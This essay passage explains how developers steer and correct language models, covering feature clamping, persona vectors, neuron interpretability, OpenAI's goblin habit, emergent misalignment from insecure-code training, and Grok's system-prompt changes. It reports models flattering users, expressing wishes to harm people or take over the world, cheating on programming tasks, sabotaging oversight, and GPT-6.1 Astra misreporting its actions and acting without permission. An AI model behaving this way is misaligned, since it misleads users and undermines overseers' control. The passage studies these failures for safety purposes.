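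Anthropic called this a "precise, surgical change" to the model's internal activations and contrasted it with fine-tuning and with telling the model to play a part. The intervention was precise in that the researchers knew which direction they had changed and by how much, but it affected the model's behaviour broadly, including in conversations about money, love and pelicans. Anthropic chose the subject and could foresee that the bridge would keep coming up, but it didn't choose the story about the car. There is therefore some reason to attribute the fixation to Anthropic, but less reason to attribute the particular sentences to it.

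The same technique could make the model flatter users. When a user claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses", the unmodified model replied that the phrase was old. With a feature for sycophantic praise clamped at five times its maximum, the model called the saying brilliant and told the user "You are an unmatched genius". Templeton and colleagues also tried to make the model more honest. When asked to forget a word, it normally claimed it had, although it can't. Raising a feature for internal conflict made the model admit this, and so did raising a different feature for openness and honesty. Since either feature was enough, neither result proves that the researchers had found the single source of the false answer. Templeton and colleagues also selected which demonstrations to present, and they say they haven't shown that any feature is useful for safety in practice.

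### Persona vectors: starting from the trait

With an autoencoder, researchers collect millions of features and then search for a useful one. Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025 in research at Anthropic, start from the trait that the developer wants to change. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) adapted their method for eight traits associated with crises in conversations with chatbots. For each trait, the procedure went as follows:

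1. The researchers wrote pairs of contrasting prompts, one to bring out the trait and one to suppress it.
2. The model answered 40 questions chosen to evoke the trait, three times each.
3. Another language model scored every reply from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence.
4. The researchers averaged the model's states over all the tokens of the replies that showed the trait, did the same for those that didn't, and subtracted the second average from the first.
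5. They tried the resulting vector at different layers and kept the layer where it strengthened the trait most while coherence stayed at 50 or above.

To steer, a developer adds the vector $v$ to the state $h$ of every token as the model writes:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it. A clamp sets a feature to a fixed level, while this rule adds the same amount no matter how strong the trait already is.

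A small $\alpha$ may have too little effect, but a large one can make the text worse. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites several experiments in which strong steering did so. A coherence threshold of 50 out of 100 is adequate for research on harmful traits but would be low for a commercial chatbot. A developer would also have to test whether the steered model still got facts and arithmetic right, because a fluent reply can be wrong.

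In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) report that steering often works less well than the much simpler method of asking the model to behave differently. To find out why, they measured how a prompt changes the model's internal states. They took a reply the model had written under an instruction to be sycophantic, ran it through the model again without the instruction, and subtracted one set of states from the other. In Llama-3.2-3B, the instruction changed the states a great deal at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas a persona vector is applied with equal strength at every token.

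Heyman and Vandeputte therefore let the strength depend on the state:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\max(0,\; w \cdot h + b)\,v.$$

In this method, training sets the list $w$ and the number $b$ so that the steered states resemble those that a successful prompt produces. If $w \cdot h + b$ is negative for a token, the method does not steer that token. It outperformed existing steering methods on three benchmarks and compared favourably with prompting on two of them.

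The new formula closely resembles a weight edit by MEND, which also pushes a layer's output along a fixed direction with a strength that depends on the input. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (ZhiW, 2026), a post by four researchers at the University of California, San Diego, shows the same relationship in another case. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had improved the mathematics of a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, by writing a program that altered its weights. Much of the small model's trouble was that it got stuck repeating itself. The post shows that Astra's edit was equivalent to steering away from repetition, with a strength that depended linearly on the model's current state.

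Steering and weight editing are therefore more similar than they seem. Both require a direction that produces the right change and a rule for when to apply it. For Golden Gate Claude, Anthropic had a good direction but applied it everywhere. For an edit about one prime minister, the hard part is specifying when the change should apply.

### How reliably steering works

Even when a developer wants a trait to change everywhere, adding the same vector can have opposite effects on different questions. Braun studied this in Llama 2-7B-Chat with 36 sets of two-choice questions about a chatbot's behaviour and personality, using vectors that were also differences between average states. A related paper, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), built each vector from 250 examples and tested it on 500 others. With every type of prompt used to build the vectors,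 the model's preference moved in the intended direction on average, but it moved the other way on between 29 and 43 percent of individual examples. For the six behaviours hardest to steer, it did so on about half.

An average can therefore hide much harm. A company could reduce a model's average sycophancy on its test questions and still make it more sycophantic with some users. Because these failure rates are public, the company could foresee that this would happen to someone, but not which conversations would go wrong.

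Each pair of contrasting examples gives a difference between two states, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. Braun found that, across the 36 behaviours, steering was more reliable when the differences agreed with one another. A developer can calculate this agreement before releasing anything, so low agreement is a useful warning sign. Suppose one trait gives the differences (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), and another gives (1, 2) and (1, −2). The average is (1, 0) in both cases, but each difference has a cosine similarity with that average of more than 0.99 for the first trait and only 0.45 for the second. The vector therefore describes the first trait well but fits neither example of the second.

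Braun also compared seven types of prompt for building the vectors. The prompts produced noticeably different directions for the same behaviour, but the resulting vectors worked about equally well. It is therefore misleading to speak of *the* direction for sycophancy.

Directions for different traits can also overlap. According to its title, *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) found that "off-the-shelf" persona vectors rival targeted steering for sycophancy. These vectors represented roles and were not built with sycophancy in mind. The paper also cites a finding that a persona's agreeableness correlates with its sycophancy, at up to 0.87. Steering against sycophancy may therefore make a model less pleasant in general. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites similar results for the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits in psychology. One study found that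 directions for these traits were good at detecting them but weaker at steering, and another found that the directions were not independent.

The effect of steering also depends on which part of the model is steered. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* reports that steering the attention parts reduced sycophancy most effectively, while steering the feed-forward parts sometimes did worse than no steering. Even with a system prompt telling them to stay truthful, Gemma-3 abandoned 52.1 percent of its initially correct answers to general-knowledge questions when challenged, and Llama-3.2 abandoned 58.3 percent.

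Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, challenges the assumption behind all these methods. If a direction represents a trait, pushing harder along it should produce more of that trait. Hewitt, however, built a single vector that steered a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. One task was to write with negative sentiment. In a second experiment, two vectors each steered well towards their own task, but their sum steered towards an unrelated third task.

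Hewitt used an optimisation procedure to find vectors with these properties, so they may be unlike anything a developer would get by averaging states. Hewitt replies that nobody has a good definition of a "natural" vector, and that optimised vectors steer better than averaged ones. The experiments show that testing a vector at one strength is poor evidence of how it behaves at another, and that two vectors that are safe separately need to be tested again in combination. They don't show that persona vectors behave as strangely as these optimised vectors.

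### The case that neurons are cleaner than they looked

Researchers turned to autoencoders because individual neurons seemed too muddled to use. A neuron here is one of the numbers in the list $k$ that ROME treats as a key, so one can write the output of a feed-forward part as a sum over its neurons,

$$Wk = \sum_j k_j\,w_j,$$

where $w_j$ is column $j$ of $W$. Each neuron thus adds its own fixed direction to the token's state, with a strength $k_j$ that depends on the text. In effect it is a small steering vector that the model already has. If each neuron had one clear job, a developer could find the right one by reading descriptions, without training an autoencoder first.

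In 2024 this looked unrealistic. When Templeton and colleagues compared random neurons with random autoencoder features, the neurons were much harder to interpret and often responded to several unrelated subjects. The standard explanation was that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent several unrelated concepts.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that this was mostly a mistake. Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 percent of these halves had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable.

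According to Cammarata, most apparent mixtures develop as a neuron begins responding to things related to what it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who looked only at the finished neuron might call these unrelated. Cammarata warns that the 90 percent figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as a single function. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

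Goodfire's technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives more specific evidence. It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through only some of its feed-forward units, or experts. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 percent. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Some neurons still responded to a mix of concepts. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had reported in January that describing a model's computation takes no more neurons than autoencoder features.

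In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron can still contribute to unrelated facts on different occasions. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes the name "John" more likely both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when the question is who wrote the fourth Gospel.

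The strongest reply so far is that even if each neuron has a clear job, a model uses too many of them for a person to read through for every token. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons each of 23 models needed per token to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9 percent. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, adds that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the results apply to those companies' unpublished designs.

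### What clean neurons would change for editing

Readable neurons would mainly help a developer foresee side effects. A developer who wanted to stop a model from naming John the Ripper might consider switching off the "John" neuron. The developer could see from a description of what the neuron adds, and for which texts, that the answer about the Gospel might suffer too, and could test that answer before release. With an edit by MEND or ROME, the developer would have to think of the connection unaided or calculate the overlap for each fact it wanted to protect.

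Neurons can also be practical tools for changing traits. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what activated them and what they contributed, and found that steering models with them worked about as well as using trained methods. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, including models in which narrow training had broad effects.

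But even a neuron that represents a single subject, such as the *Titanic*, can contribute to many answers, and changing it can affect all of them. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Those neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact, which makes the mechanism easier to understand but doesn't isolate the fact. The errors would probably fall on closely related questions, as when MEND's edit about Mexico's president also changed the model's answer about the vice president.

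The same work suggests a way to check whether a deletion is real. Some developers train models to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge. In tests on cybersecurity, most of the methods that Shone and Dunlap examined appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. An output test can't easily distinguish the two, because the model gives no dangerous answer in either case. Inspecting the neurons can help a developer tell them apart and judge whether the knowledge could come back.

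## OpenAI's goblins and the insecure-code experiment: narrow training with wide effects

Anthropic deliberately made Golden Gate Claude keep mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge, but OpenAI did not intend ChatGPT to start mentioning goblins in late 2025. The goblin habit came from training for one optional personality and spread to conversations where nobody had selected that personality. Earlier that year, researchers had trained a model to write insecure code, and it also began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. In both cases, narrow training had effects far outside its subject, which model editing is meant to avoid.

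### How one word spread

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the first clear sign came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its replies for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked the team to include those words. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

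A few months later, GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures much more often, and OpenAI looked again. This time it found that most of the goblins came from users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of several personalities that ChatGPT offered. The system prompt for Nerdy told the model to be "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" and to undercut pretension with playful language. The parts that OpenAI has published don't mention creatures. Nerdy produced only 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of "goblin". Per response, the word was therefore about 78 times as common under Nerdy as elsewhere:

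$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78.$$

The prompt could explain some of this, but not the growth from one model to the next. OpenAI suspected that its reinforcement learning was responsible. It used Codex, its programming agent, to compare training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2 percent of the datasets in the audit, the reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to the outputs with those words. In Northeastern Global News' *ChatGPT has a goblin problem*, the computer scientist Christoph Riedl explains that a model may pursue a rich idea like "nerdy" in a very narrow way.

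OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To find out whether the habit stayed there, it tracked the two words during training with and without the prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions. They can rise this way and still be concentrated under Nerdy. For example, if 2 percent of replies with the prompt and 0.02 percent of replies without it mention a goblin, a tenfold increase brings the rates to 20 percent and 0.2 percent. Goblins are then more common in both conditions, but a user is still far more likely to meet one under Nerdy.

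In actual use the spread was less even. According to OpenAI figures reproduced by Northeastern Global News, goblin references rose from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 by 3,881.4 percent under the Nerdy personality, 737.3 percent under Quirky and 452.9 percent under Cynical. They hardly changed or fell slightly under Professional and Efficient.

OpenAI explains the spread by a feedback loop:

1. The reward favours playful replies.
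2. Some of the replies that score well contain "goblin".
3. Reinforcement learning makes the model produce such replies more often.
4. OpenAI reuses some of the model's outputs as examples for fine-tuning.
5. Fine-tuning on these examples makes the word more likely still.

A loop like this can turn a slight preference into an obvious habit. Suppose one reply in 1,000 contains a goblin and each round of training multiplies the odds by 1.5. After ten rounds the odds are 58 times as high, and about one reply in 18 contains a goblin. OpenAI has not published the real rates. When it searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tic words, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

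The evidence for this explanation is good but indirect. The reward favoured the words, and they became more common both with and without the prompt, but OpenAI doesn't report training a comparison model without the reward. It writes that the evidence "suggests" transfer from the Nerdy training.

### Four remedies and what each controlled

OpenAI first retired the Nerdy personality, in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. It could do this quickly because it only had to stop offering a setting, without changing the model's weights. If the rates under the other personalities stayed the same, about a third of the mentions would have remained.

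Next, OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured the creatures. This comes closest to removing the cause, but it only affects later training, so a model that has already learned the habit keeps it.

OpenAI also filtered training data that contained creature words. This is more direct than changing a reward, but a word filter catches only the words on its list, and OpenAI discovered the raccoons and pigeons only when it investigated further. Because a user who asks for a fantasy story may want goblins, OpenAI aimed to make them "less likely to over-appear or show up in inappropriate contexts", which meant changing the model's tendency to mention them rather than fixing a specific output.

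OpenAI had begun training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, so the changes to training came too late for that model. Although GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed as soon as they tested the model in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction to its prompt there to discourage this. An instruction takes effect at once and works even if nobody knows the cause, but it leaves the habit in the weights. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the model to mention the creatures.

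OpenAI dealt with one unwanted word by withdrawing a product setting, changing future training and writing an instruction. It did not edit the model's weights directly, although it had access to them, the training data and the reward. A weight edit would have been a poor fit because the methods descended from ROME replace the answer to a question about a known subject, and the word "goblin" could appear in a metaphor about almost anything.

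As with Golden Gate Claude, the case for attributing the output to the developer is stronger for its general style than for its particular words. OpenAI chose the playful style but not the mentions of goblins, and at first it didn't know that its reward favoured them.

### Insecure code and malicious answers

The goblins were harmless, but an experiment that Jan Betley and colleagues published in 2025 showed that much worse behaviour can spread in a similar way. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers to 6,000 requests for help with Python programming (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). The requests were ordinary, but the answers contained security holes and didn't warn the user about them. When the researchers then asked the model about subjects unrelated to code, some of its answers expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world.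 They named the effect emergent misalignment, where "misalignment" means behaviour that conflicts with what developers and users want.

The size of the effect depends on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the often-quoted 20 percent rate comes from eight questions that Betley's team selected afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions the team had fixed in advance, 6 percent of the answers were misaligned. The 6 percent figure is the better estimate, though even these questions invited misaligned answers, for instance by asking what the model would do as ruler of the world. Most answers were still normal, so a developer who tried only a few questions could easily miss the change.

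According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the wider effects did not appear after training on secure code, or after training on insecure code when the request gave an educational purpose for it. Insecure code alone therefore can't be the cause, since what the model learned from it depended on why the user had asked for it. A developer who inspected only the answers in the two insecure datasets would have had little reason to expect such different results.

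Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 models with public weights, and scored over a million responses. Because any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training a little, they counted a model as affected only if training on insecure code made it significantly worse than training on secure code. GPT-4o was affected. Of the other 12, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B were affected in both of two training runs, and three more were affected in one. When DeepSeek-V3.1 had to finish a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust, the version trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while the version trained on insecure code described confronting the person with a gun.

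Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on datasets of incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and each dataset caused more misalignment than the insecure code did. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on the bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurdly wrong advice, and it is harder for a person to spot in a dataset.

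The OpenAI team then replaced the examples with a reward, as in the goblin case. They trained the reasoning model o3-mini by reinforcement learning, giving higher scores to incorrect answers. This also produced broad misalignment, although a score contains far less information than a written answer. In its reasoning, the model sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy" persona. In a more realistic test, models that had learned to cheat on real programming problems showed no broad misalignment, but they deceived users and sabotaged oversight more often.

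Even harmless data can have some effect. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in this field, fine-tuned a model on unusual tastes in art and music, and 5.88 percent of the model's coherent answers were misaligned. The figure was 4.52 percent with a dataset of scatological preferences and 4.01 percent in an earlier experiment with deliberately flawed code. These numbers are only roughly comparable because the setups differ, but a filter for malicious examples would have passed both harmless datasets.

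### Why the effect spreads

Researchers still disagree about the cause. The best-known explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a malicious character the model learned in pre-training. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o's internal states before and after fine-tuning, and identified the ten features that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest of these features was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering the original model towards this "toxic persona" made it malicious, and steering the misaligned models away from it suppressed the behaviour.

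Training, on this view, strengthens whatever makes the examples more probable. A character who enjoys doing harm is more likely to write code with hidden security flaws, so strengthening that character lowers the training loss. It also strengthens the character's opinions about violence and money. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. They searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. If they are right, the malicious answers draw on fiction that the developer neither wrote nor meant to reinforce.

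A rival explanation is that fine-tuning weakens the model's safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that behaved better at the start deteriorated more, which fits this account, although they warn that such models may be more sensitive to any fine-tuning. But when Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so the loss of refusals can't be the whole explanation.

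*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) describes a further proposal, from Soligo and colleagues, that a model can become malicious in general with a smaller change to its weights than it needs to become malicious only in code. Fine-tuning on a single fact has a similar problem, since training there also makes an easy change that fits the examples, however broad its effects.

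Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the explanation based on characters and argue that the spread is ordinary generalisation, which a developer can predict. Before any fine-tuning, they recorded the model's internal state $h(x)$ for each of 822 questions that people had put to chatbots. They also calculated $c$, the average state for the questions in the harmful training data. The distance of a question from the training data is then

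$$d(x) = 1 - \cos\big(h(x), c\big),$$

where cos is the cosine similarity. If $c = (1, 0)$, a question with the state (0.8, 0.6) has a distance of 0.2, and one with the state (0, 1) has a distance of 1. After fine-tuning, the nearer questions drew more malicious answers. The average rank correlation over 12 combinations of model and dataset was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the same models before fine-tuning.

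That correlation overstates how well the method works for a single question. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the layer that predicted best, though many other layers showed the same pattern. A language model assigned the scores, and its ratings had a correlation of only 0.60 with human ratings. The distance shows where misalignment is likely to appear if a dataset causes it. It doesn't show whether the dataset is dangerous, because a developer could calculate the same distances for a harmless one.

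The format of the data also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, the rate of misaligned answers fell by an average of 52.5 percent. They also took the direction associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, but the second model got worse. There is therefore probably no universal "evil" direction that a developer could find once and switch off in every model. These results don't invalidate those of Wang and colleagues, whose steering changed behaviour in both directions. A malicious character could be part of the mechanism, with similarity to the training data determining where it appears. In November 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* still described the reason for such broad generalisation as contested.

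### Preventing the spread

Researchers have made more progress in preventing this misalignment than in explaining it. The simplest method is to stop training earlier. Schreiber and Goldstein tested each model repeatedly during fine-tuning and found that it usually learned the task before it became misaligned. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had reached 93 percent of its final skill at writing insecure code after 8 of 40 steps, with no significant misalignment. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, an earlier version had at least 90 percent of the skill without the misalignment. In the other two, the last safe version had 75 and 87 percent. They couldn't inspect intermediate versions of GPT-4o, but training it with much smaller updates removed 76.5 percent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 percent of the task performance.

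In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) prevent narrow training from having wide effects by putting a one-sentence system prompt that asks for the unwanted trait before each training example. They then use the trained model without that prompt. In one test, all the training answers were in Spanish and in capital letters. When the prompt "You always speak in Spanish" came before each example, the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English. Their explanation is that the prompt already makes Spanish likely, so training does little to increase the model's general tendency to answer in Spanish.

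The same method reduces emergent misalignment. With the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the training examples, three datasets that normally cause broad misalignment caused very little, and the models still learned their narrow tasks. This may also explain the result of the educational control. If the user has asked for insecure code, the request accounts for the insecure answer, and there is less pressure for training to change the model's general character. The protection is incomplete, because some system prompts could still bring out misaligned answers after training, including prompts that only concerned writing code.

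The goblin habit spread to conversations without the Nerdy prompt, even though OpenAI gave its reward only when that prompt was present. The prompt may have failed to contain the habit because, as Tan and colleagues found, an inoculation prompt has to describe the unwanted behaviour, and an instruction to be playful doesn't describe a fondness for goblins. They also studied only fine-tuning on written examples, and left open whether their results hold for reinforcement learning. Reusing the model's outputs as training data may also have spread the habit. If OpenAI trained on Nerdy replies without the Nerdy prompt, the model would have learned them as ordinary replies, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it removed the prompt.

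Kaczér and colleagues compared methods that a company could use to prevent broad misalignment when customers fine-tune its models. A good method must also let the model learn what the customer wants. Customer fine-tuning makes it harder to say who controls the model's behaviour, because the company supplies the model, the customer supplies the data, and the result may be one that neither intended.

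| Method | How it works | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on change | Adds a cost when the model's probabilities move away from the original model's | Hinders tasks that need very different behaviour |
| Preventive steering | Adds an "evil" persona vector during training, so that the weights have less reason to move that way | Can stop reinforcement learning from working at all |
| Inoculation prompt | Asks for the bad behaviour during training | Protected a model with 32 billion weights better than one with 7 billion |
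| Random good examples | Mixes ordinary helpful answers into the data | Only moderate protection, and less coherent replies |
| Selected good examples | Mixes in the answers that misaligned models find least likely | Needs several deliberately misaligned models to make the selection |

The penalty resembles the second term in MEND's loss, except that it measures the change on the new training data instead of on unrelated inputs. The last method did best overall. For each possible example, it compares the average loss of the misaligned models, $L_{\text{mis}}$, with the loss of the aligned model, $L_{\text{al}}$:

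$$s = \frac{L_{\text{mis}} - L_{\text{al}}}{L_{\text{al}} + \varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a constant that stops examples with an unusually low $L_{\text{al}}$ from dominating. If the aligned model's loss is 1, a misaligned loss of 1.5 gives a score of about 0.5 and one of 1.1 gives about 0.1. Training on the first example pushes harder against misalignment. Kaczér and colleagues nevertheless conclude that no method is perfect yet.

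A developer can also try to repair a model afterwards. Wang and colleagues found that 120 examples of secure code were enough to remove the misalignment that insecure code had caused in GPT-4o. Correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5 percent of answers misaligned. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternated between harmful and safe financial advice while training a model with 14 billion weights, and at first 40 safe examples seemed to repair it. But the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones, and most of the rapid repair disappeared when the researchers made the lengths similar. They used a different model and different data, so this doesn't refute the result for GPT-4o, but it is a reason to check whether a repair has changed the model's behaviour or mostly the style of its answers.

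### Withdrawing a whole model

A developer that can't cleanly remove an unwanted trait from a model can still withdraw the model or decide not to release it. OpenAI has done each once.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users excessively. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they probably made the shift larger.

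OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway. On the Sunday night after the release, it changed the system prompt to reduce "much of the negative impact quickly", and on Monday it started a full rollback to the previous version. It later said it would treat problems of personality and behaviour as reasons to block a launch.

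In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had been due in October, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* in the *Wall Street Journal* (Zeff, 2026). The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that it had become worse in two respects and wasn't reliable enough to release safely. It wasn't always honest about which actions it had taken, and it continued with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

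*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent, and OpenAI had to weigh that ability against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) quotes Jain on the difficulty of finding the line between "staying within scope, but also avoiding laziness". Beaumont, writing for the Associated Press, called the decision a delay, but Zeff reported that OpenAI was dropping the release and would work on the safety of future models instead.

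Rolling back the update removed its improvements along with its flattery, and holding back GPT-6.1 Astra meant going without a model that was better at finishing tasks. But neither remedy required OpenAI to know which weights or which part of the training had caused the trouble. Returning to an earlier version also restores behaviour that the company and its users already know, so its effects are easier to predict than those of a weight edit or another round of fine-tuning.

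The two cases differ more in what OpenAI knew before release. For GPT-4o, it had favourable measurements and a vague warning from people, and it trusted the measurements. OpenAI's own tests had identified both faults in GPT-6.1 Astra. A company that knows about faults before release could hardly say later that it had not foreseen the harm, even if it could not remove the faults from the weights.

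### Does finding the cause amount to control?

One can read the goblin case as evidence that developers can correct unwanted behaviour. OpenAI traced a strange habit to one reward signal, removed that signal, and says the investigation produced new tools for auditing its models and fixing the causes of problems. Research on emergent misalignment also supports this reading, since developers can now test for it during training, stop training earlier, or add a sentence to the training data.

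Riedl takes a much less favourable view, arguing that companies commit a whole data centre to training for months, have little influence over what happens once it has started, and may discover an unwanted behaviour only months later. The dates in OpenAI's account support this. OpenAI first counted the goblins in November and retired Nerdy in March, and by the time it understood the cause, it was already training the next model. Riedl somewhat overstates the lack of influence, because Schreiber and Goldstein could stop fine-tuning before most of the harm appeared, though they knew what they were looking for and their runs lasted 40 steps.

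The goblins were also an unusually easy case, because anyone can search for a word and compare the replies that contain it with those that don't. No single word marks flattery, and OpenAI's tests missed it in 2025. Wang and colleagues say that their success with the toxic persona was helped by similar advantages. They already knew which behaviour they wanted to explain, a language model could recognise it easily, and they compared the model before and after a short round of training. A developer looking for an unknown fault after months of training would have none of these advantages.

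Developers have therefore gained control, but mostly by getting better at diagnosing and correcting faults after they appear. OpenAI's account came too early to include results from a model trained without the goblin reward, so the case for this remedy, the most fundamental one, depends on the diagnosis being right. Even a perfect diagnosis wouldn't show that OpenAI could have confined the Nerdy style to users who selected it from the start, which precise control of a single behaviour would require.

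Developers can also reasonably be held responsible for more once they understand what caused a behaviour. In November 2025, OpenAI could plausibly say that it hadn't expected a personality setting to affect everyone else's conversations. After publishing its explanation in April 2026, it could no longer say that it didn't expect such effects from a similar reward. Knowing about a behaviour can also bring it closer to being the developer's own expression. The first goblins were an accident, but a user who runs OpenAI's command to bring them back to Codex gets something OpenAI knows about and has decided to offer.

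## Grok's system prompt: control by written instruction

OpenAI needed months to trace ChatGPT's goblins to a reward signal. When Grok, the chatbot developed by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in May 2025, xAI could say within two days that an employee had changed Grok's instructions, and at what time. At the time, xAI also owned the social network X, where users can tag @grok in a post and get a public reply. xAI controls these replies partly through the system prompt, which it changed often in 2025, sometimes with results it said it hadn't wanted.

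### Why an instruction is quick but not exact

Write $s$ for the system prompt and $x$ for what the user writes. The user receives $M(s, x)$, the model's response to the two together. If the developer replaces $s$ with a new prompt $s'$, the users get

$$M'(x) = M(s', x) \quad \text{for every input } x.$$

Editing the system prompt does not change the weights of $M$. The developer only has to type a sentence, can undo the change by restoring the old text, and can read exactly what has changed.

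But $s'$ enters the calculation for every $x$, including questions far outside the intended scope. A developer can write a condition into the prompt, such as "if the user asks about South Africa". Ordinary software would check that condition exactly, but a language model processes it as more text, and the weights determine how much it affects an answer about baseball. Patrick Hall, who teaches machine learning at George Washington University, made much the same point in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), saying that models don't "precisely understand their system prompts".

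### May 2025: one subject in every reply

An employee changed Grok at 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, according to xAI's account in Newsday (2025). The company said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated its policies. That day, Grok answered questions about baseball, video games and a streaming service's new name with remarks about violence against white South African farmers, a subject Musk often posts about. The computer scientist Jen Golbeck sent it a photo from a dog show, asked "is this true?", and got a reply about white genocide.

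xAI restored the previous prompt, and by Thursday the replies seemed to have stopped. Late that day the company published its explanation. It did not name the employee or say exactly what the change was, as VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* pointed out.

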